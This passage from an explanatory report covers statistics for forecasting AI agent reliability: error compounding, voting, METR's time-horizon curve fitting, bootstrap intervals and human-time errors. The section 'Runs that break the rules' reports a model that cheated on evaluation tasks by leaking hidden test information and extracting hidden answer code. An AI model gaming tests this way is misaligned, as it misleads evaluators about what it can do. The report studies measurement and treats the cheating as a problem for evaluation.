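If the model makes one error in 1,000 moves and *k* = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves. Voting therefore gives a 99.9 percent chance of solving the whole million-move puzzle, which would otherwise contain about 1,000 errors. The success rate is still the product of the success rates of all steps, but voting makes each step far more reliable than a single model call. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so long tasks remain affordable. But if each call has to make several moves, the cost rises exponentially with the number of moves per call, because whole sequences rarely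 match.

Voting works only if the steps are small enough that the model is likely to produce the right answer and no wrong answer is more likely. If the model gives a particular wrong answer more often than the right one, voting makes the error more likely. When the ratio is 60 to 40, for example, requiring a lead of three votes selects the right answer only 23 percent of the time, and requiring a lead of five selects it only 12 percent of the time.

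Votes also have to be reasonably independent, because a single step where the model is consistently wrong would ruin the run. In a trial that ran the model twice on 10,000 moves, it never got the same move wrong both times. Over the full puzzle, though, Meyerson and colleagues found more moves with two wrong first votes than the one or two that independence would predict, especially when they accepted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. One move took 18 rounds of voting.

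Sinha and colleagues found only marginal gains from majority voting in their running-sum task. This is compatible with the result from Meyerson and colleagues, who gave each voter only the current position. In the running-sum task, the model answered without reasoning and saw its whole history, so all the votes were based on the same misleading context.

The puzzle suits this method unusually well. The researchers supplied a correct strategy, a short description captures the whole state, and they could measure the error rate in advance because they knew the right moves. Voting on individual steps can't fix a bad plan, and planning errors are prominent among the failures in HORIZON. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that it's an open question whether important real tasks can be split this finely. Even so, their result means forecasters can't work out the limits of a system from its underlying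 model's error rate alone.

### Are outcomes all or nothing?

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, surveyed 1,547 papers on agents and long tasks. They call independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". A null model is a simple assumption that researchers test data against. The experiments on context, self-conditioning and recovery support this view. Chen and colleagues go further and propose that long runs tend either to end fine or to derail catastrophically.

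Their main evidence is Vending-Bench, in which an agent manages a simulated vending-machine business and runs can exceed 20 million tokens (short pieces of text). According to the survey, capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model fell into a loop in some runs and rarely recovered. These breakdowns had no clear connection to the context filling up. Profit is measured on a continuous scale, so pass-or-fail scoring alone doesn't explain the contrast. But this is one simulated business, and runs can differ widely without forming two separate groups.

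The survey also cites work on coding agents, which found that warning signs appeared before failures and that failures were concentrated after the agent had located the right code. These findings are evidence against the assumption that errors at each step are independent, but they don't show that outcomes are all or nothing.

Even a clear split between flawless and failed runs would not rule out independent errors, because the *p*<sup>*n*</sup> model also produces both kinds of run if no recovery is possible. The timing of failures is more informative. Under *p*<sup>*n*</sup>, the hazard (the rate of failing at a given point, given no failure before it) is the same at every step, and nothing earlier in the run predicts a failure. Warning signs and clusters of failures contradict this, whatever the final outcomes are.

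Other data fit the claim less well. In the failed BFCL runs that Fan and colleagues examined, 64 percent of the steps were correct, so it is hard to call those runs catastrophic derailments. The sharp drops in HORIZON are in averages over tasks, so they don't show whether repeated runs of the same task split into two groups. Differences in difficulty between tasks can also create such groups without any run derailing. The claim is plausible for long, open-ended work, but there is little evidence for it.

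If some runs derail while the rest stay on track, a forecast is more useful when it gives the probability of derailment and a separate range for the runs that stay on track. For example, if 80 of 100 runs of a simulated business earn about $1,000 each and the other 20 earn nothing, the average is $800, which is not close to what any single run earns.

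## How a time horizon and its interval are computed

METR estimates a time horizon by fitting a two-parameter curve to an agent's results on tasks of different lengths. This method does not use a per-step error rate.

### From tasks to pass rates

The suite that METR has used since January 2026 contains about 230 tasks in about 80 families of one to 20 similar tasks. Sixty-six are single-step questions that take a person seconds. Most of the rest come from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take up to 30 hours, and five come from RE-Bench, a set of research problems in machine learning. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) gives examples. Picking out the shell script from four file names takes 3 seconds. Working out from examples how to convert data from one format to another and writing a program to do it takes 56 minutes. Making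 a program 30 times faster at testing trading strategies takes 8 hours.

Most of the human times for long tasks are estimates. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), people completed timed attempts for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The RE-Bench tasks all count as eight hours because METR gave people that long and told them to get the best score they could.

METR converts graded task scores to pass or fail, with the pass mark set at human level. For HCAST, the pass mark is the target human testers had to reach, and for RE-Bench it is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. An agent that falls just short gets zero, the same as one that does nothing. When Kwa and colleagues used the graded scores instead, the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 59 minutes to nearly two hours. They considered this an overstatement because averaging half marks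 is easier than matching a person half the time.

Kwa and colleagues, and METR in a later analysis, run the agent eight times on each task rather than six. The agent's pass rate on a task is the share of those runs that it passes.

### The success curve

METR assumes that the probability of success falls with human time *t* along a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that flattens out near 0 and 1:

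*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*β*</sup>)

When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives one half, so *h* is the 50 percent horizon. The slope *β* determines how fast the probability of success declines with task length. The odds of success, which are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, equal (*h*/*t*)<sup>*β*</sup>, so every doubling of human time divides the odds by 2<sup>*β*</sup>.

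Solving for *t* gives the horizon at any success rate *q*:

th<sub>*q*</sub> = *h* (1/*q* − 1)<sup>1/*β*</sup>

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports an average slope of roughly 0.6 per doubling of human time on its suite, which is a realistic value for a worked example. Each doubling divides the odds of success by e<sup>0.6</sup>, or about 1.8. In the formula above, the same slope is 0.6 / ln 2, or about 0.87.

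For an agent with *h* = 4 hours and *β* = 0.87, 1/*q* − 1 is 1 at 50 percent, so the horizon is 4 hours. At 80 percent, 1/*q* − 1 is 0.25. Raising this to the power 1/0.87 gives 0.203, and multiplying by 240 minutes gives a horizon of 49 minutes. This is about a fifth of the 50 percent horizon, in line with the factor of four to six that Kwa and colleagues found for real models. Using the unconverted value of *β*, 0.6, would give 24 minutes, about half the correct result.

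The curve also gives a success rate for every other length.

| Human time | 15 min | 49 min | 2 h | 4 h | 8 h | 16 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted success | 92% | 80% | 65% | 50% | 35% | 23% |

### Fitting the curve

METR fits each agent separately, choosing the *h* and *β* that make its observed results most probable. If the agent's pass rate on a task is *S* and the curve predicts *p*, the task contributes

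*w* [*S* ln(*p*) + (1 − *S*) ln(1 − *p*)]

to a total that the fit makes as large as possible. Suppose the agent passes six of eight runs, so *S* is 0.75. Leaving out the weight *w*, a prediction of 0.75 scores −0.56, the best possible value. A prediction of 0.5 scores −0.69 and one of 0.95 scores −0.79. Overconfident predictions cost the most, which gives a few surprising failures on easy tasks a strong pull on the whole curve.

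The weight *w* is one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in the family. In a family of 16, each task has a weight of a quarter, so the family counts four times as much as a standalone task. With equal weights it would count 16 times as much, even though its tasks partly test the same skill. METR found that dropping the weights changed the horizons by less than 10 percent. By comparison, correcting an error in the fit in March 2026 lowered recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 20 percent.

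The curve has only two parameters, so it can't fit every feature of the data. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the method, uses Claude 3.7 Sonnet as an example. The model succeeded on about 60 percent of tasks that take one to two hours, yet its 50 percent horizon was 59 minutes, because it failed every task of two to four hours and those failures lowered the curve at shorter lengths too. The critique objects to drawing large conclusions from the 14 tasks in the range that determined the result. That is a fair warning about relying on a single horizon estimate, but reading the horizon directly off the one-to-two-hour tasks would be no safer, because the critique gives their success rate an error of 15 percentage points either way. The bootstrap is meant to show how much such small groups of tasks affect the estimate.

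### Resampling families, tasks and runs

METR's bootstrap is hierarchical, meaning it resamples at several nested levels. It first draws 80 families at random, with replacement, from the 80 in the suite, so some families appear more than once and about 29 are missing. It then draws tasks within each family and runs within each task in the same way. Finally, it recalculates the weights, refits the curve and records the horizon. Kwa and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times to get their intervals.

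Each level represents something that could have gone differently. METR could have chosen other kinds of work (families) or written other problems of the same kind (tasks), and the agent could have had better or worse luck on the same problem (runs).

GPT-5's results on tasks of about two hours suggest that luck contributes little to the uncertainty in average success. Suppose the agent passed half its runs on the one-third of those tasks where its results were mixed. With six runs per task, differences between tasks would then account for 92 percent of the variance in measured pass rates, and chance between runs for the other 8 percent. Unlimited runs per task would narrow the error bar on average success by only 4 percent, while doubling the number of tasks would narrow it by 29 percent.

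METR came close to testing this when it moved its evaluations to the Inspect software and reran five models on the same 170 tasks. The estimate for Opus 4.5 fell 7 percent, from 289 to 270 minutes, although its interval ran from about 105 to about 1,260 minutes both times. GPT-4o's estimate changed the most, falling from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes, a factor of 1.5. These differences include any effect of the new software as well as luck, so luck alone probably changes the estimates even less. This fits METR's later analysis, which ranks the choice of tasks as the main source of uncertainty, ahead of the choice of statistical model.

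### Why the intervals were a factor of two and then widened

In the worked example, the chance of success falls from 50 percent on a four-hour task to 35 percent on an eight-hour one. An error of 15 percentage points in the measured success rate near the horizon therefore changes the estimated horizon by about a factor of two. If tasks vary as much as they did for GPT-5, it takes about 30 independent tasks to bring the 95 percent margin down to 15 points. METR's suite is much larger, but many of its tasks are so short or so long that they provide little information about where the curve crosses 50 percent, and tasks in the same family partly repeat one another.

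The interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from November 2025, was typical in size. METR estimated the model's horizon at 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes, so each end of the range differs from the estimate by a factor of 2.2.

The upper end of the interval becomes less precise as an agent's time horizon approaches the length of the longest tasks, because few tasks are then clearly too long for the agent. This was the case for Opus 4.5 in December 2025. A commenter on *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*, a LessWrong post, noted that the model passed about a quarter of the tasks that take two to four hours but about half of those that take four to sixteen. Because the pass rate showed so little decline on longer tasks, the model passed most of the long tasks in some resamples. The curve fitted to such a resample slopes gently and doesn't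 fall to 50 percent until a length far beyond that of most of the tasks.

The long tasks that METR added in January 2026 brought that upper end down, but METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models pass almost everything in it. In March, METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives the result as a 50 percent horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. No task in the suite takes longer than 30 hours, so the part of the interval above 30 hours comes from extending the logistic curve past the data. The lower end is firmer because METR has tasks on both sides of 8.5 hours, though the human times for most of the long tasks are estimates. The 16-hour figure is best read as a lower bound,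 and the 55-hour figure as a sign that METR had no useful upper bound.

### Comparing two models

*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, another critique, calls METR's confidence intervals "egregious" and says its chart hides them. Two models can sometimes be told apart even when their intervals overlap, for two reasons.

Two time horizons can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. If each interval extends a factor of two either way, the intervals overlap until one horizon is four times the other. But both estimates are unlikely to be far off in opposite directions at once. If their errors are independent, the margin for the ratio of the two horizons is a factor of 2<sup>√2</sup>, or about 2.7, so a threefold difference is statistically significant.

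The other is that the errors aren't independent. If METR happens to choose unusually easy two-hour tasks, every model gets too long a horizon, and much of that error cancels in a comparison. For two models with equally uncertain horizons whose errors have a correlation *ρ*, the margin is a factor of

2<sup>√(2 − 2*ρ*)</sup>

Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.40 between models' successes on the same tasks, after allowing for task length. If the errors in the horizons are correlated to the same degree, the margin falls from 2.7 to 2.1. This is consistent with METR's remark that error bars for comparisons are "a bit smaller". The smaller margin still does not make fine rankings meaningful, and in the same note METR dismisses the question of whether a new model is 10 or 20 percent ahead of the previous best.

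METR's published intervals can't show this advantage because METR resamples separately for each model. Measuring it requires drawing the same tasks for both models in each resample and recording the ratio of their horizons. Comparing scores task by task has a similar effect. GPT-4o's interval was 4.2 to 18.1 minutes before the change of software and 2.8 to 12.4 minutes after it. The two intervals mostly overlap, yet GPT-4o scored significantly higher with the old software in a task-by-task test.

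Another way to compare two agents is to count how often one has a longer time horizon than the other across the bootstrap samples. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) does this for different software around the same model. Opus 4.5 had a longer horizon with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, than with METR's simple loop in 50.7 percent of the samples, about what one would expect if there were no difference. In 14.5 percent of the samples, GPT-5 had a longer horizon with OpenAI's Codex than with METR's Triframe, which generates several possible actions and carries out the one it rates highest. The second result leans towards Triframe, but neither difference is significant at the usual 95 percent level, which would require a share below 2.5 or above 97.5 percent.

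### Ten attempts at one task

An evaluator with only one long task cannot fit a curve or resample tasks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models on a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. One model finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer checkpoint (a version saved later in development) finished it in 6 of 10.

If the attempts are independent and have the same chance of success, the number of successes follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in ten tosses of a biased coin. An exact 95 percent interval contains every success rate that the result doesn't rule out. For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the lower end is 7 percent, where the chance of three or more successes is 2.5 percent. The upper end is 65 percent, where the chance of three or fewer is 2.5 percent. For 6 of 10, the interval runs from 26 to 88 percent.

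Going from three successes to six is weak evidence of any improvement. If both versions were equally good and the nine successes fell at random among the 20 attempts, the newer version would get six or more about 18 percent of the time. AISI would need about 42 attempts with each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30 and 60 percent.

Using the same task doesn't reduce the uncertainty here as it does in METR's comparisons, because chance variation between separate attempts doesn't cancel. The binomial interval also covers only that variation, which is the lowest of METR's three levels. Another network could be much easier or harder, and more attempts at this one wouldn't reveal that.

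A forecast for a longer attack is even vaguer. Under the formula for independent steps, success rates of 7 and 65 percent over 32 steps correspond to 91.9 and 98.7 percent per step. Over 100 steps, those per-step rates give a 0.02 to 26 percent chance of success, even before accounting for dependence between real steps.

Many evaluations use a simpler formula, the average score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which the average of many independent results follows a bell curve. Miller (2024) recommended it for language models in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) replied in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* that it works for benchmarks with thousands of questions but usually makes error bars far too narrow on small ones. They recommend other methods, including Bayesian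 intervals. The table compares three methods for ten attempts. The Bayesian column starts from the assumption that all success rates are equally likely.

| Successes in 10 attempts | Normal approximation | Exact binomial | Bayesian credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2% to 58% | 7% to 65% | 11% to 61% |
| 6 | 30% to 90% | 26% to 88% | 31% to 83% |
| 10 | 100% to 100% | 69% to 100% | 72% to 100% |

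The approximation works reasonably well for six successes in ten attempts but fails for ten, where it gives an interval of zero width. An agent with a true success rate of 90 percent passes all ten attempts 35 percent of the time. Mainly for this reason, the nominal 95 percent interval contains the true rate in only 65 percent of such tests. The approximation fails in the same way near zero successes, which matters for safety evaluations because a dangerous ability often first appears as zero successes or one. An ordinary bootstrap doesn't help, because resampling ten passes always produces ten passes.

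Treating clustered data as independent can make error bars too narrow even when the total number of runs is large. Six runs on each of 230 tasks make 1,380 results, but with the GPT-5 pattern, treating them as independent would make the error bars less than half as wide as they should be. Miller's remedy is to calculate the standard error from clusters of related questions, which more than tripled it on some popular benchmarks. This method needs many clusters, however, and ten attempts at each of three networks count as only three, too few for the normal approximation.

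METR's hierarchical bootstrap accounts for the clusters, but it too can resample only the tasks in the suite. An agent that passes all the longest tasks in the suite will pass them in every resample, regardless of how it would do on other tasks of the same length.

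## What the time-horizon interval leaves out

METR's bootstrap redraws the tasks and the runs but applies the same calculation to every resample. The shape of the success curve, the human times, the scoring rules and the kind of work in the suite all stay fixed. METR chose each of these, and another careful evaluator could have chosen differently. Some alternatives change a horizon by a few percent, while others change it by more than the full width of the interval.

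### The shape of the curve

The error that METR corrected in March 2026 concerned the slope. METR's program had used regularization, a common way to keep estimates from becoming extreme, by subtracting a penalty that grew with the square of *β*. In a note from the same month, METR's Alexander Barry explains that the penalty made every curve too flat. For a strong model, a flatter curve crosses 50 percent at a longer human time, so removing the penalty shortened recent horizons by up to 20 percent. It tended to lengthen the horizons of weak models. The bootstrap could not have revealed the mistake because it applied the same penalty in every resample.

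Even without the penalty, occasional failures on very easy tasks flatten the whole curve, which lengthens a strong model's 50 percent horizon. Barry showed this by changing Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every run on tasks under 15 minutes. The change lowered its 50 percent horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results are strictly better.

Barry then tried eleven other ways of fitting the data. One method assumes that an agent has at least a 0.5 percent chance of failing any task, however easy. Another gives all models the same slope, and several average over tasks of similar length instead of using a fixed formula. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50 percent horizon and 2 in the 80 percent horizon. Most gave a shorter 50 percent horizon than METR's curve, by up to 35 percent for recent models. The choice of method generally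 mattered less for other models, because their horizons are further from the length of the suite's longest tasks.

Barry tested how well each method predicts by leaving out one family of tasks at a time, fitting the curve to the rest and predicting the missing results. Using one slope for all models gave the lowest error on both measures, which suggests that a separate slope for each model adds more noise than information. This method estimates Opus 4.6's time horizon at a little over 8 hours. Several other methods, including METR's own, did almost as well, so the data favour this shorter estimate only slightly.

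The assumed curve also affects the width of the interval. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* estimated the horizons with local regressions, which rely on tasks close to the length being estimated, and got somewhat wider intervals with a similar overall trend. A logistic fit also uses much shorter and longer tasks, which narrows the interval, but the narrower interval is justified only if the curve has the right shape.

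### The choice of tasks

About 15 percent of METR's tasks are public, including all five from RE-Bench, so they could have been in a model's training data. Leaving out the public tasks changes most models' 50 percent horizons by only 5 to 10 percent, but Opus 4.6's horizon drops from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop comes from the RE-Bench tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.5 passed at most half of its runs, while Opus 4.6 passed between 86 and 100 percent.

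Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at optimisation problems, which make up RE-Bench. Barry therefore attributes the drop to the strong influence of a few tasks. The bootstrap already covers that kind of luck, so the private-only result mostly shows why the interval is so wide. The private-only result also can't rule out that developers train on similar tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that many of the tasks of roughly two to three hours are cybersecurity contests and machine-learning problems, fields in which developers are working hard to improve their models.

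Resampling can't account for a change in the population of tasks. When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, it kept 155 of the 170 tasks, though it revised 53 of them. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 percent, from 138 to 214 minutes, while the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent. Most of the new estimates were within the old intervals, but one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, below its old lower bound of 4.0. The old interval allowed for an entirely new set of tasks, so a miss is a little surprising when so many tasks were unchanged. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for selecting them. In that case, the two suites measure slightly different quantities.

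### Errors in the human times

Barry estimated how accurate the human times are by comparing different people's times on the same task and by checking experts' estimates against measured times. About 80 percent of single attempts are within a factor of 3 of a task's true length. The lengths of most of the longest tasks are based on expert estimates, 80 percent of which are within a factor of 4.

Errors of this size can shift a horizon as well as widen its interval. Suppose the suite lists several tasks at an estimated 16 hours, but some really take 8 hours and others 32. Because the suite contains few tasks that really take 32 hours, more of these estimates are too high than too low. An agent that passes these tasks therefore appears to handle longer work than it does. The LessWrong reanalysis that widened the intervals by 14 percent measured the spread that such errors add but didn't correct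 this shift.

A simple check is to count every task longer than 8 hours as an 8-hour task. This lowers the 50 percent horizons of recent models by 10 to 15 percent. But it doesn't correct errors in times under 8 hours, such as a 2-hour task listed at 6 hours.

Barry also used a method called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". Nobody can remove the errors from the human times, but it is easy to add more and see what happens. Barry multiplied the human times by random factors, with a spread based on his estimates of the real errors, and refitted the curve to 200 altered datasets at each level of added noise. If *λ* is the amount of added noise as a multiple of the noise already present, he modelled the average effect on the horizon *h* as

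*h*(*λ*) = *h*(0) e<sup>*bλ*</sup>

and used the simulations to estimate *b*. At *λ* = 1, the data contain twice the original noise (measured as variance). At *λ* = −1, they would contain none. For Opus 4.6, the result implies that doubling the noise multiplies the horizon by about 1.57. Dividing by the same factor gives an estimate without noise, which is 7 hours 38 minutes instead of 11 hours 59.

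The last step is weak because all the simulations have more noise than the real data, and the correction assumes that the same relationship holds with less. The correction also depends on assuming the right size and form for the errors. Even within the simulations, doubling the noise in the data for Opus 4.6 raised its horizon by anywhere from 0 to 150 percent in 95 percent of them. Barry therefore can't rule out a true reduction of anywhere from 0 to 60 percent. For models before Opus 4.5, the correction made little difference to the 50 percent horizon.

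Even if every task were timed exactly, the human times would depend on who was timed. METR thinks its times are probably too long for experts in their normal jobs, because the people it timed had little context for each task. In an earlier note, METR said that top engineers would be faster, and that using the arithmetic mean instead of the geometric mean would raise the average times by about 25 percent. The times would also rise if METR treated a failed six-hour attempt as evidence that the task takes longer than six hours.

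Holmes and Schmitt (2026) showed in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* that such choices can have a very large effect. Project Euler is a website that publishes mathematical programming problems and records how long after publication each user first submits the right answer. For 50 problems, Holmes and Schmitt defined human time as the geometric mean of the fastest solvers' times, and varied how many solvers they included. The AI models' answers are the same in every row of the table.

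| Solvers included | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest 1 | 2.7 h | 2.7 h | 1.7 h |
| Fastest 5 | 4.3 h | 3.4 h | 2.6 h |
| Fastest 10 | 7.2 h | 4.3 h | 4.0 h |
| Fastest 20 | 17.9 h | 8.4 h | 9.2 h |
| Fastest 50 | 107 h | 37.5 h | 44.9 h |

With the five fastest solvers, the 90 percent bootstrap interval for GPT-5.4 runs from 2.7 to 10.1 hours, which covers only a small part of the range in its column. Even the ranking depends on the number of solvers, since Opus 4.6 is ahead of Gemini with ten and behind it with twenty. The bottom rows exaggerate this variation, because many of the slower solvers may have started hours or days after publication. METR avoids that distortion by timing people under controlled conditions, but its results also depend on whom it recruits.

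### When a doubling of time is not a fixed step in difficulty

METR's curve assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and fitted a curve of the form

ln[*p*<sub>*j*</sub>(*t*) / (1 − *p*<sub>*j*</sub>(*t*))] = *α*<sub>*j*</sub> − *β f*(log<sub>2</sub> *t*)

Here *p*<sub>*j*</sub>(*t*) is model *j*'s probability of success, *α*<sub>*j*</sub> is its ability and *β* is a common slope. The function *f* converts human time into difficulty. If *f* is a straight line, this is the common-slope curve that did best in Barry's test. Nguyen and Fithian instead used a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, that can only rise. Barry had also tried splines, but fitted a separate one to each model. Nguyen and Fithian's 26 models share a single spline, so there is much more data for estimating its shape.

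They then built a fuller model using item-response theory, a statistical method used in many school tests to estimate question difficulty and student ability together. Each task has its own difficulty, which varies around the value that *f* predicts from its human time, and tasks in the same family tend to deviate in the same direction. The model also allows for similar results across an agent's repeated runs on a task. If runs were independent and the common-slope curve gave the right probabilities, about 60 percent of the sets of runs would be all successes or all failures. In METR's data, 83 percent are, so the pattern in GPT-5's results on two-hour tasks holds more widely.

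The fitted *f* is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is flat. In that range, a small change in an agent's success rate greatly shifts the point where its curve crosses 50 percent, so horizons there are hard to determine even with many tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian tested their two statistical models by splitting the 79 task families into five groups and predicting the results in each group from the other four. Both beat the common-slope curve on all twelve measures. Most of the improvement came from AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for these AI models fall outside METR's original 95 percent intervals. But for most individual AI models, the improvement in prediction is too small to distinguish from chance. The old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest AI models, so the flat stretch affects estimates of past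 time horizons more than the latest ones. There could be another flat or steep stretch beyond 30 hours, where METR has no tasks.

The abilities *α*<sub>*j*</sub> from the fuller model, when rescaled to METR's units, match METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than the fuller model's own horizons do. So METR's horizons may measure general ability on the suite well even where they poorly estimate the task length at which an AI model succeeds half the time.

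### Runs that break the rules

The scoring rule matters most when agents cheat, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in June 2026 and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same basic agent software. On one task, the model put code in its intermediate submissions that exposed information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR treated the runs with cheating.

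| Treatment of cheating runs | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 h | 5 to 40 h |
| Leave out | 71 h | 13 to 11,400 h |
| Count as successes | over 270 h | not given |

Counting cheating as failure estimates how well the agent does by permitted means, but it underestimates the agent's ability if the agent could have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Leaving out the runs with cheating works if the agent would have done as well on those tasks as on others of the same length, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when it is stuck. Leaving them out also left METR without data for several informative long tasks, and the upper bound rose to 11,400 hours, more than five working years. Counting cheating as success estimates the length of task on which the agent can satisfy the scoring program by any means.

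The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, while the upper end of the standard interval is 8 times the lower end. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-run trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI to judge that the model was not significantly ahead of the best existing ones at software and research.

The need to detect cheating adds further uncertainty. Language models, keyword searches and people flag suspicious runs, and several reviewers then decide how to score them. Any cheating they miss counts as success. METR also believes that prompts and task wording affect how often models cheat, so the same model could get a different horizon with different instructions.

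### Other kinds of work

METR found that horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software. Horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceived images poorly. If that ratio applied to Opus 4.5, its horizon for visual computer use would be about 3 to 7 minutes, which even a perfectly precise interval for software would not include.

In some kinds of work, the time a task takes a human is a poor guide to whether an agent can do it. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR found only a weak relationship between human time and success in video understanding. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success, although the price should roughly reflect the hours of work. METR also reports that agents do much worse when the evaluation covers the whole result instead of just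 what a program can check. It is therefore uncertain, even within software, whether a time horizon measured on one set of tasks applies to another.

The broadest evidence comes from *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), which tested 41 language models on text-based tasks drawn from more than 6,000 job tasks in a US government database. People with experience of the work estimated how long each task takes and rated the answers. Overall, a manager would accept 60 percent of the models' answers without edits.

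Success rates fell only slowly as tasks took people longer. A tenfold increase in human time lowered the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the odds) by 0.27, compared with 1.08 when Mertens and colleagues analysed METR's data. If the success rate started at 60 percent, a tenfold increase in task length would lower it to 53 percent with the first slope and 34 percent with the second. In 11 of the 22 groups of job tasks, including legal and healthcare work, the slope was not statistically different from zero.

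When the curve relating success rate to task length is nearly flat, the time horizon is extremely sensitive to errors in the success rate. With a slope of 0.27, an error of three percentage points near a 50 percent success rate changes the horizon by a factor of 2.8. With a slope of 1.08, the same error changes it by a factor of 1.3. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates at a fixed task length.

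Errors in the workers' time estimates would make the curve look flatter than it is. To explain the whole difference from METR's data, though, the estimates would have to be off by a typical factor of 5.5, which Mertens and colleagues consider implausible. Barry's figures for METR's expert estimates imply a typical error of about a factor of two.

The study's design is a more likely explanation for part of the difference. Each task had to fit into a single prompt, and the models were told to answer in at most 700 words, without working with files or software over many steps. A job that takes a person two days may lose much of what makes it long when reduced to this format. The results are therefore strong evidence that METR's success curve doesn't apply to short written answers in other occupations, but weaker evidence about agents that have to do the whole job.

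### Combining the errors

Independent errors that multiply a result add up on a logarithmic scale in the same way that ordinary independent errors add up in hours. If they have factors *F*<sub>1</sub>, *F*<sub>2</sub> and so on, the combined factor is

*F* = exp(√[(ln *F*<sub>1</sub>)² + (ln *F*<sub>2</sub>)² + …])

Suppose the choice of tasks contributes a factor of 2, the choice of curve 1.5 and the human times 1.4. The squared logarithms are 0.48, 0.16 and 0.11, which add up to 0.76. The square root is 0.87, and exp(0.87) is about 2.4. Multiplying the three factors would give 4.2, but that would require all three errors to be at their limits in the same direction. The largest source dominates because the logarithms are squared, so eliminating the other two would only reduce the combined factor from 2.4 to 2.

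Applying a factor of 2.4 to an estimate of 12 hours gives a range of 5 to 29 hours. This range is valid if the errors are independent, equally likely to go either way and roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, and if all three factors cover the same share of the probability. METR's factor of 2 comes from a 95 percent interval, but the factor of 1.5 is the spread between the methods Barry happened to try, and nobody knows what share of the probability it covers.

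The formula also fails when an error is more likely to go one way. For Opus 4.6, most of the other curves and the correction for noisy human times lower the estimate, so the centre of the range should move down as well as the range getting wider. If the SIMEX estimate of 7 hours 38 minutes is right, a factor of 2 around it gives 3.8 to 15 hours, and much of the range from 5 to 29 hours is too high. The size of the correction is very uncertain, so the final range should be wider than 3.8 to 15 hours.

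A forecaster also cannot apply the corrections one after another as if they were separate. For Opus 4.6, the common slope alone lowers the estimate by about 30 percent, and SIMEX alone lowers it by 36 percent. Barry got 7 hours 51 minutes when he used SIMEX with the common slope, whereas applying the two reductions in turn would give about 5.3 hours. The corrections overlap because noisy human times are part of the reason METR's individual slopes are too flat.

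Barry concludes overall that reasonable choices of method generally leave the estimates inside METR's "very wide" intervals. This holds for each of his changes to the estimate for Opus 4.6, whose interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. With only private tasks and the SIMEX correction, however, four different curves give estimates from 5 hours 9 minutes to 5 hours 36 minutes, around the lower end of the interval. The single changes of method also give little support to the interval's upper half.

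Each definition of the time horizon needs its own estimate and interval, because widening a single interval doesn't resolve a disagreement about what to measure. A forecaster has to decide which definition bears on the question. The geometric mean of the three values for GPT-5.6 Sol, taking the last as 270 hours, is about 60 hours, but that number doesn't describe what the model can do without cheating or how often it can get past the scoring program. Averaging a horizon for software with one for visual computer use also gives a number that describes neither.

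## From 50 percent success to higher reliability

METR reports time horizons mainly at 50 percent success because that is the easiest level to estimate. Someone who wants to rely on an agent needs to know its time horizon at 80 or 99 percent success, which depends heavily on the shape of the success curve for short tasks.

### A half-life for agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest possible curve. It comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. Ord assumed that an agent has the same hazard in every minute of a task, counting in minutes of human time. The probability of success then halves with each additional *h* minutes:

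*S*(*t*) = (1/2)<sup>*t*/*h*</sup>

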